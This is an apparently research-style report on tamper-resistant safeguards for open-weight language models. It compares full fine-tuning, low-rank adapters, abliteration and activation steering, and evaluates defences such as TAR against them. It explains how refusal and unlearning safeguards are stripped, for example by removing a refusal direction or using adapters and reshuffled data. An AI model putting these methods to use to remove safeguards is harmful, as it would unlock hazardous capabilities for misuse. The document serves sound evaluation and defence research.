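# Attacks on fine-tuning-resistant language models through low-rank adapters, steering and direct weight edits

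## Safeguards, fine-tuning and the different ways to change a model

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and change. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests, and may also try to remove certain hazardous knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo both safeguards. Researchers use the term tampering for changing a model's weights or internal activations to weaken its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives a stated kind of tampering with a stated amount of computation. Several research groups have built models intended to resist tampering, mostly by making ordinary further training fail. But there are other ways to change a model, some of which need much less computation than training.

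### What training changes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights, billions of numbers mostly arranged in matrices, determine how it computes these probabilities. Activations are the intermediate results of this computation. The weights stay the same across inputs, while the activations change with each input and exist only while the model runs.

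Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass information through the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes it briefly. Each token position has a vector that initially represents the token. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its output to them, and the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Since the layers share these vectors, a direction in the vector space can represent a property that later layers act on, such as whether a request looks harmful.

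A loss is a single number for how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. On ordinary text it is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed put. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

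Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. The gradient describes only how the loss changes with small changes to the present weights, so it may not indicate that a much better model lies farther away.

### Why the safeguard has to live in the weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so much of its protection can sit outside the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, close accounts and patch mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes once the weights are public: users can trivially switch off any filter that ships with the model, no one can monitor use centrally, and no one can take a release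 back. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because it can't reach the copies people already have.

What remains is whatever the developer has built into the numbers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe such safeguards as "tied to the model weights" and count them among the few protections an open-weight model can have at all. (Closed models have some of the same exposure, since researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that providers sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still rates safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove.)

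The attacker in this setting can read and alter every weight and activation, works offline, and can return to a clean copy after each failed attempt. The defender can act only once, before release. Qi and colleagues distinguish two things a developer might want. Average-case safety means that an ordinary user who adapts the model for an innocent purpose doesn't accidentally remove its safeguards. Worst-case security means that no adversary can remove them on purpose. Most claims of tamper resistance are about worst-case security, and they need stated limits. Qi and colleagues compare them to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

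Casper and colleagues concede that an attacker who fine-tunes long enough on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this laborious. A claim of resistance therefore has to specify an attack budget, meaning the compute, data and number of attempts allowed to the attacker. A developer can also run such an attack itself before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

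### Refusing and not knowing

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a model decline harmful requests it may be able to answer. The model keeps the knowledge, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that fine-tuning attacks often only remove refusal, teaching the model little it didn't already know.

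Knowledge restriction, also called unlearning, aims to remove or block a model's hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an attacker who bypasses such a model's refusals still gets nothing useful, because the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Their method further trains an existing model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards those of a model with a novice's knowledge, while its activations on other text stay the same.

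It is hard to tell whether that removes knowledge or only hides it. The difference matters for tampering because an attacker can restore hidden knowledge with a small change to the model, but needs data to teach it knowledge it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made models that lacked the knowledge by filtering weapons-relevant biology text out of the training data before training. The filtered models, of 6.9 billion weights each, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, whereas attackers have consistently undone safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer.

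### Four routes

Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. The attacker picks examples of the wanted behaviour, computes the loss on them and takes gradient steps, so the method needs gradients throughout. It also needs memory, because the computer has to hold a gradient and some running statistics for every weight as well as the weights themselves. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the requirement for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, at 1.2 terabytes. For smaller models the cost is modest. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, among the longest that anyone has reported, ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and Casper and colleagues think that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (The estimates are far apart, presumably because model size and the amount of text vary so much.)

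A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrices frozen and trains a small addition to each matrix the attacker selects. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, hence "low-rank". Training requires gradients only for these thin matrices, which can contain as few as 0.01% as many numbers as the model. Hu and colleagues cut the training memory for GPT-3 to 350 gigabytes this way. After training, the attacker can add the product to the frozen weights, which leaves an ordinary model that runs no slower than the original. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older result by Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of compute.

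A direct weight edit changes a model's weights by a formula, without training. The most relevant example for this report is "abliteration". Arditi and colleagues ran a model on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average activations, which is called the refusal direction. They then altered the weight matrices so that no layer could write along that direction. The method uses no gradients or examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that it costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Other direct edits include pruning, which deletes selected weights.

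Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed such vectors from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one set of activations from the other. This requires no gradients (though some other researchers search for the vector by gradient descent) and takes little more compute than running the model on two short texts. Steering's weak point is reliability. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a vector's effect depends on the activations it is added to and on what the later layers do with them, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) collects reports that steering is fragile and very sensitive to how strongly the vector is applied.

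Steering and editing are closely related. Turner and colleagues liken their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", constants that someone could also write into the model permanently. Similarly, an attacker can remove a direction either from the activations at run time or from the weights that produce them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats these two versions as mathematically identical in effect but as different threats. A run-time change lasts only while the attacker controls the software that runs the model, whereas an edited model is a file that the attacker can pass on to people who know nothing about the method.

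### One function, many descriptions

A model's parameterization is the choice of numbers used to describe and change it. One function can have many parameterizations. For example, $f(x) = abx$ is the same function when $a = b = 1$ as when $a = 1000$ and $b = 0.001$.

Those two descriptions give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to training. The slope of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $bx$, and with respect to $b$ it is $ax$. In the first description both slopes equal $x$, so a gradient step changes both numbers equally. In the second they are $0.001x$ and $1000x$, so the same step barely changes $a$ and changes $b$ a lot. The effect of a gradient step thus depends on the description as well as on the function. Hu and colleagues accurately call LoRA a "reparametrization", since the attacker starts from the same function as in full fine-tuning but adjusts it through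 different numbers.

### How researchers score an attack

Knowledge restriction is usually measured by accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous facts and ask about precursor and neighbouring knowledge. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while later work such as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects that serves as a standard check on utility (how well a model still does ordinary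 tasks), fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An attack on such a model succeeds to the extent that it raises the WMDP score again.

Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. They add that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since it may not be able to combine the facts. The first inference is less certain than it looks, because Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy can be uncorrelated with whether a model has unlearned certain kinds of weapons knowledge. Scores above the 25% expected from random guessing are also hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues got 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so a model that climbs to 40% after an attack may have recovered hazardous biology or may have got better at taking tests. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues also scored models on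 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone.

Refusal is measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer instead of a refusal, usually as judged by a second model. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request). Arditi and colleagues edited the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and tested it on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The second figure is the relevant one for open weights, since the attacker controls the system prompt.

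A high rate can also be misleading, because a model badly damaged by tampering may comply with every request without giving a useful answer. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore grade each answer from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, which accounts for whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. For their main comparison, they count only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth.

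Kuo and colleagues tested a direct weight edit on models hardened against fine-tuning with other researchers' methods, and measured the attack success rate on one benchmark. All the models were versions of one Llama model with 8 billion weights. Without hardening, the edit raised the rate from 13% to 85%. With SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. With TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, it rose from 5% to 26%. These rates are generous to the attacker, because a request counted as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit got through. SEAM therefore gave little protection against a kind of attack it wasn't built for, while TAR gave quite a lot, though the edit still multiplied its rate by five.

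## The view that resistance to a stated set of attacks is progress

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the defence that kept the attack rate to 26% in that test. The people who built it think a developer should list the attacks a safeguard has to survive, train the model against some of them, test it against the rest, and add whatever gets through to the next round of training. On this view, a model that withstands most of two dozen attacks is a real improvement on one that withstands hardly any, even if someone later finds a successful attack outside the list.

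Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, note that some researchers thought protecting language models from people who can change their weights was intractable, since no method had yet provided much protection. They claim only to have shown that progress is possible. They expect attackers to get round such safeguards eventually and want tamper resistance to be one protection among several. They also argue that tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a company may fall short of this if anyone can easily modify its model to cause critical harm.

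### Self-destructing models

TAR builds on an idea from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a published model to be useless as a starting point for a harmful task while staying useful for other tasks. To measure this, they compared an attacker who adapts the published model with one who trains a model from random weights on the same data:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

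Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $M$ measures performance on it, $\theta$ is the published weights and $\theta^r$ is random weights. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of adaptation methods the attacker can try, and its size roughly represents the attack budget. If the result is zero or less, the attacker gained nothing by downloading the model.

This standard is modest because it still allows an attacker to succeed by starting over. It also depends entirely on what $\mathcal{F}$ includes. Henderson and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning with a search over its settings and left adapters to future work.

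Henderson and colleagues' training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts the original weights to make this attack less effective, while keeping the model good at a task the defender wants to preserve. The method adapts meta-learning, which other researchers had used to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to find weights from which it learns the harmful task slowly.

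The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies with the gendered pronouns replaced. The model had to remain able to identify a person's profession but not their gender. The attacker could try 50 fine-tuning settings and choose among them using the same data that decided the final score, a generous allowance. At every size of training set, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a model trained from random weights. Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps was enough to produce near-random results against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating any attack, made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned.

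Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this is very different from a chatbot that knows about pathogens. They also concede that an attacker might escape the defence by resetting part of the network. They reply that resetting throws away some of the expensive training that made the model worth downloading, so the defence has still raised the attacker's costs. This seems right for any attack that does a lot of damage to the model, but the argument is much weaker against a change that takes little compute and leaves the rest of the model intact.

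### How TAR trains a model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Mazeika (2024) describes TAR as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to withstand the attacks. Mazeika, who helped lead the project, credits Henderson and colleagues with the inspiration.

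TAR begins with a safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned a fixed random vector to each token and trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards these vectors. The later layers then receive something close to noise instead of information about the text. For refusal, they used a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to refuse.

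The tamper-resistance training then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the case of hazardous knowledge:

1. Starting from the current weights, simulate an attack by fine-tuning on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At points along the attack's path, compute a tamper-resistance loss on other hazardous text. This loss is low if the safeguard still holds.
3. Average the gradients of that loss, and add the gradient of a retain loss, which is low if the model is still good at ordinary tasks.
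4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and update them with the combined gradient.

In symbols, TAR looks for starting weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average tamper-resistance loss after a simulated attack, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The retain loss on a harmless text $x$ is

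$$L_{\text{retain}} = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's residual-stream activations, and $\theta_0$ is the weights after the first safeguard. The squared term penalizes the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

Solving this exactly would be impractical. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the total change that an attack makes to the weights, then $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \delta(\theta)$, and the exact gradient of the tamper-resistance loss is

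$$\Big(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta)$$

The derivative of $\delta$ describes how every step of the attack would respond to a change in the starting weights. For this model, it is a matrix with eight billion rows and columns. TAR drops this derivative, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack would make the same change from any nearby starting weights. Researchers in meta-learning had used this approximation before, but only experiments can show whether it is good enough here.

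The defender also needs fewer simulated runs because the first ten steps of a 64-step attack are themselves a ten-step attack. One run therefore provides attacks of many lengths, though they are not independent of one another.

### Why maximizing entropy worked

A fine-tuning attacker tries to reduce cross-entropy, which for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The obvious defence is to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy, as MLAC does. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this and found that the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low later. Such a defence would delay a real attacker by a few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted the loss to stay flat at a high value, so that further training wouldn't help the attacker.

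They got this by maximizing entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is highest, at $\log V$, when the model gives the same probability to all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is about 11.76. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.76, whichever token is correct. If entropy stays at its maximum throughout the attack, the attacker's loss can't fall.

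A model can have a very high cross-entropy because it is confidently wrong, and it may still contain the information. Henderson and colleagues had run into this problem with their two-way classification task, where a model that always gives the wrong gender has in effect learned the right one. Their solution was to let the simulated attacker recalibrate the model's outputs. Maximizing entropy avoids the problem because a uniform guess reveals nothing about the answer.

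It's less clear why maximizing cross-entropy failed at the later steps in particular. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very large loss at the first step could outweigh the losses at all later steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they capped the loss. The case for using entropy is mostly empirical.

The defense also held for longer than the simulated attacks lasted. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. With LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't use simulated attacks, the loss fell in fewer than 20 steps to the level at which the hazardous knowledge returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, and longer ones kept the test attacker's loss higher for longer. This suggests that defenders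 can increase resistance by using more computation, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve the method gradually.

### The results on hazardous knowledge

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, and the WMDP questions, on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the other two, each lasting 500 steps. They compared TAR with several other methods, including RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. "Ordinary accuracy" in the table is the score on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one.

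| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, before attacks | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary accuracy, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary accuracy, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

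RMU and TAR look about equally good to a developer who tests only the unattacked models. In biosecurity, RMU removed 39 points of accuracy, and the average attack restored 34 of them. TAR removed 42 points, and the average attack restored 7.

TAR lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.6 points in the biosecurity case and by 10.6 on average, whereas RMU lowered it by less than two. The trade-off is partly adjustable. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of the weight, ordinary accuracy was 62.5% and biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%. Lost accuracy on ordinary subjects matters when comparing defences, because a model with random weights would resist every attack. Tamirisa and colleagues' adaptation of SOPHON, a defence for image models, held biosecurity accuracy to 28.3% after the attacks, but its ordinary accuracy was 27.2%, barely better than guessing.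 An adapted version of MLAC scored 49.1% on ordinary subjects, but the attacks brought its biosecurity accuracy back up to 50.6%.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested what each stage of TAR contributes. With only the first safeguard, biosecurity accuracy was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. With only the training against simulated attacks, it was 47.3% before and 35.5% after, so an attacker would have gotten more correct answers without attacking the model. They describe the first safeguard as important for strong tamper resistance, but these figures suggest that it mainly keeps the unattacked model from answering and that training against simulated attacks provides nearly all of the resistance.

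Tamirisa and colleagues report that when the safeguard holds, the attacked model also does badly on ordinary subjects. They find this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. But the loss also affects honest users whose training data happens to contain some hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on data without such material seems to be safe. After they fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

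The 26 attacks are probably weaker evidence than their number suggests. Twenty of them trained on the same collection of biology text, which the simulated attacks had also used, and differed only in settings such as the optimizer, the learning rate or the amount of text per step. Only two used hazardous text that was entirely new to the defence. The figure of 35.2% is also an average, while an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Henderson and colleagues' formula accounts for this by taking the maximum over $\mathcal{F}$.

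The stated scope has shrunk as well. The paper's abstract still claims resistance to "thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the revised results are for 500 steps, because Qi and colleagues found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. Someone who holds this view can fairly reply that this is how the process should work. Outsiders could check the claim because it specified a number of steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem and revised their results.

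### The weaker result on refusal

To make refusal resist tampering, Tamirisa and colleagues used a different tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. They then ran five full fine-tuning attacks, each on a few hundred conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attack success rate on HarmBench averaged 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% for the TAR model. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but both of its tables have 63.9%.)

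A fall of less than nine points is little protection, since the attacker still gets a harmful answer to nearly two requests in three. TAR also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safeguards. Before any tampering, these succeeded 31.4% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 14.7% on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

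One likely reason for the weak result is that the model still has the knowledge it does not output. Another is that the defender's loss doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss high, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, whereas maximizing entropy does. Maximizing entropy would be hard here, because a model can't produce a polite refusal while giving every token the same probability.

The comparison still supports the general point about testing. Representation Rerouting, a defence against jailbreaks, had by far the best rate before tampering, at 1.4%, and the worst afterwards, at 84.8%.

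### The argument from patching

The most important experiment for this view was a small one on TAR. Earlier versions of TAR failed against an attack that trains in two stages, one on ordinary text and one on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the attacks simulated during training and retrained the model. Retraining lowered biosecurity accuracy after the two-stage attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, which is close to guessing.

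The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were two-stage attacks, which can account for little more than two points of the drop, so the average for the other 24 must have fallen from about 44% to about 36%. The patch therefore helped against attacks it wasn't designed for. It also didn't depend on a close match with the simulated attack, since the test version ran for 500 steps and took the two stages in the opposite order.

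This is the best evidence that a defender can make progress by patching. If patches also protect against similar attacks, each one leaves the attacker with fewer to find. Otherwise the attacker would just move on to the next attack, and the list would only be a record of old ones. Published lists also make progress measurable. Hossain and colleagues have since run the same nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, which let them conclude that a newer defence called Triplet may be the most robust of its kind while preserving capabilities.

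The experiment doesn't report ordinary accuracy with and without the patch, so readers can't tell how much the patch reduced it. A more serious weakness is that the two-stage attack was full fine-tuning, like all the attacks TAR already simulated. Resistance that generalizes from one kind of full fine-tuning to another may not generalize to a different way of changing the weights.

### Could the same method cover adapters?

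None of the simulated attacks used LoRA, and only two of the 26 biosecurity test attacks did. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied for LoRA attacks and for some learning rates outside the range they had trained against. Citing the patching experiment, they expected future work to fix this easily.

Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a paper that Roger wrote with Aghyad Deeb. In a comment under the post, Roger wrote that all existing tamper-resistance techniques could be broken, and gave TAR's failure against LoRA as an example. Julian Stastny, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that this would be "a pretty devastating issue" for the motivation of the TAR paper, because nobody fine-tunes open-weight models by any method other than LoRA.

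Roger thought TAR's failure to resist LoRA was "not that devastating". TAR takes a set of fine-tuning methods as its input, so Roger expected a developer could add ordinary LoRA to the set and train against it. But Roger found it "not reassuring" that resistance to full fine-tuning didn't extend to LoRA without that training.

Both objections have merit, and they are compatible. Stastny's is about which attacks belong on the list. If most attackers use LoRA, then a list with 24 full fine-tuning attacks and two LoRA attacks is badly weighted, and a good average on it is weak evidence about how a released model will handle the attacks it faces. A supporter of the stated-scope view can fully accept this and change the list. Roger's worry is harder to answer. A developer can add LoRA because it is well known, but the failure of resistance to carry over to LoRA suggests that the next unfamiliar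 method may get through as well.

Roger doesn't share the optimism about patching. Elsewhere in the discussion, Roger calls good robustness to fine-tuning "hopeless" if the attacker has full access and decent resources. Roger also argues that individual fine-tuning attacks are much harder to patch than individual jailbreaks. The patching experiment is some evidence against this, but only for attacks that closely resemble those already on the list.

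The list also covers only part of the problem it is meant to address. In the talk, Mazeika defined weight tampering as any attack that perturbs or edits the weights, which would include abliteration and other direct edits. Tamirisa and colleagues trained and tested only against supervised fine-tuning attacks, and they leave the wider range of tampering techniques for future testing.

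## The view that resistance must hold against every cheap way of changing the model

Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can try the easiest method first, then the next easiest, until one works. People who hold this view therefore put little weight on a list of two dozen attacks that are nearly all full fine-tuning, because attackers can also use adapters, direct edits and steering. The argument is stronger for models with open weights, because one successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone else.

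### The lowest score an attacker can reach

This view has a simple formal version. Let $\theta$ be the released model and $\mathcal{A}$ a class of attacks, each of which turns $\theta$ into an altered model $a(\theta)$ at a cost $c(a)$. $S$ is a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and $U$ is a utility score. Worst-case resistance is

$$R_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; S\big(a(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \le B, \;\; U\big(a(\theta)\big) \ge u$$

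Here $B$ is the attack budget and $u$ is the utility floor, the lowest utility at which the altered model would still be worth having. Worst-case resistance is the lowest safety score that any attack in the class can reach within the budget while keeping utility at or above $u$.

If a class of attacks $\mathcal{A}'$ lies inside $\mathcal{A}$, then $R_{\mathcal{A}'}(\theta) \ge R_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta)$, because the minimum is taken over fewer attacks. A defence that resists every cheap attack therefore resists cheap full fine-tuning too, but a defence that resists full fine-tuning may have no resistance once the class includes adapters. Testers try only some of the attacks in a class, so the lowest score they find is an upper bound on the true worst-case resistance.

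Even a small addition to the class of attacks can change the result. Qi and colleagues took three of the full fine-tuning attacks from TAR's original evaluation and repeated each one five times, changing only the random order of the training data. Originally, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. These attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and the results led Tamirisa and colleagues to limit their claim to 500 steps. Five runs do cost more than one, so a stated budget should include the number of attempts. But when a run costs tens of dollars, a budget that allows only one isn't very realistic.

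Hossain and colleagues set their utility floor with a test of general knowledge, but Qi and colleagues' measurements of a released TAR model show how much the choice of test can matter. The model scored 55.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, compared with 65.7% without TAR. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4%, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. This model would pass a floor of 50% on MMLU but fail the same floor on mathematics before anyone had attacked it. If no altered version of a model reaches the floor, there are no versions over which to take the minimum, and a developer could claim perfect resistance for a broken model. A claim of worst-case resistance should therefore include the unattacked model's scores on several kinds of task.

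### What a narrower claim should look like

Two attacks in TAR's original evaluation differed only in that one trained all the weights and the other trained a low-rank adapter. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the adapter attack largely broke the safeguard. Qi and colleagues confirmed this result and wrote that it "could be considered a security failure" if attackers are allowed to use adapters.

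This failure was hard to see in the average score, because only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version they examined used adapters. If 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy on hazardous questions at 30% and two adapter attacks raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%. The defence then looks sound, even though an attacker who knows about adapters can raise accuracy to 65%.

Qi and colleagues think a developer who makes a general claim about a defence has to test it against the whole range of possible weight changes. For a narrower claim, in their view, the developer has to say which tools the attacker may use and then search thoroughly among those tools. Qi and colleagues make this point by comparing defences to safes, whose burglary ratings specify which attacks they cover. In the standard published by UL (2009), an American certification organisation, a TL-15 rating covers attacks with tools on the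 door and front face only, so a buyer can know that it doesn't cover the back. TL-15X6 covers the door and the whole body, and other classes add torches or explosives.

A label of this kind for TAR's biology safeguard might read "full fine-tuning, 500 steps, average of 26 attacks; adapters sometimes succeed; direct edits untested". This is much less impressive than "tamper-resistant", but a developer could see from it what further tests to run.

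The comparison with safes probably makes narrow claims look stronger than they are. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful to a shop owner because an alarm or guard may interrupt the burglar. Nobody interrupts a person working on downloaded weights, so an attacker who fails today can continue tomorrow.

### When a defence only hides the gradient

Researchers who defend image classifiers had much the same argument several years earlier about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker usually finds the alteration by computing the gradient, which is how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the loss. Gradient masking can block this search by making the gradient uninformative or unusable, but it doesn't make the classifier any better at recognising altered images.

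In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the defenders had set for attackers.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold it exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defenders reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% with the encoding and adversarial training combined. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if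 each digit rose smoothly from zero to one. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone and to 30% with both. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made it less effective. Athalye and colleagues think this happened because the model was trained only against a weak attack.

They list five signs of masking:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
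- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Letting the attacker make larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, an attack with fewer advantages does better than it should, or giving the attacker more freedom helps less than it should. With thermometer encoding, for example, attackers reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 67% using images made with a different classifier, but only to 80% by attacking it directly.

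TAR's failure against adapters looks similar. Full fine-tuning can in principle reach any weights that an adapter can, so when only the adapter succeeds, full fine-tuning has missed weights that would have worked. The likely reason is instability at the start of training. Qi and colleagues found that in the first few steps of full fine-tuning, the TAR model's gradients became extremely large and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the model. When they changed the attack to avoid this instability, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the biology questions.

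Fine-tuning the TAR model on the biology text it was meant to keep handling normally largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. Some facts in that text may have helped with the questions, but the simplest explanation is that the model had kept most of the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour in a model defended with RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards noise.

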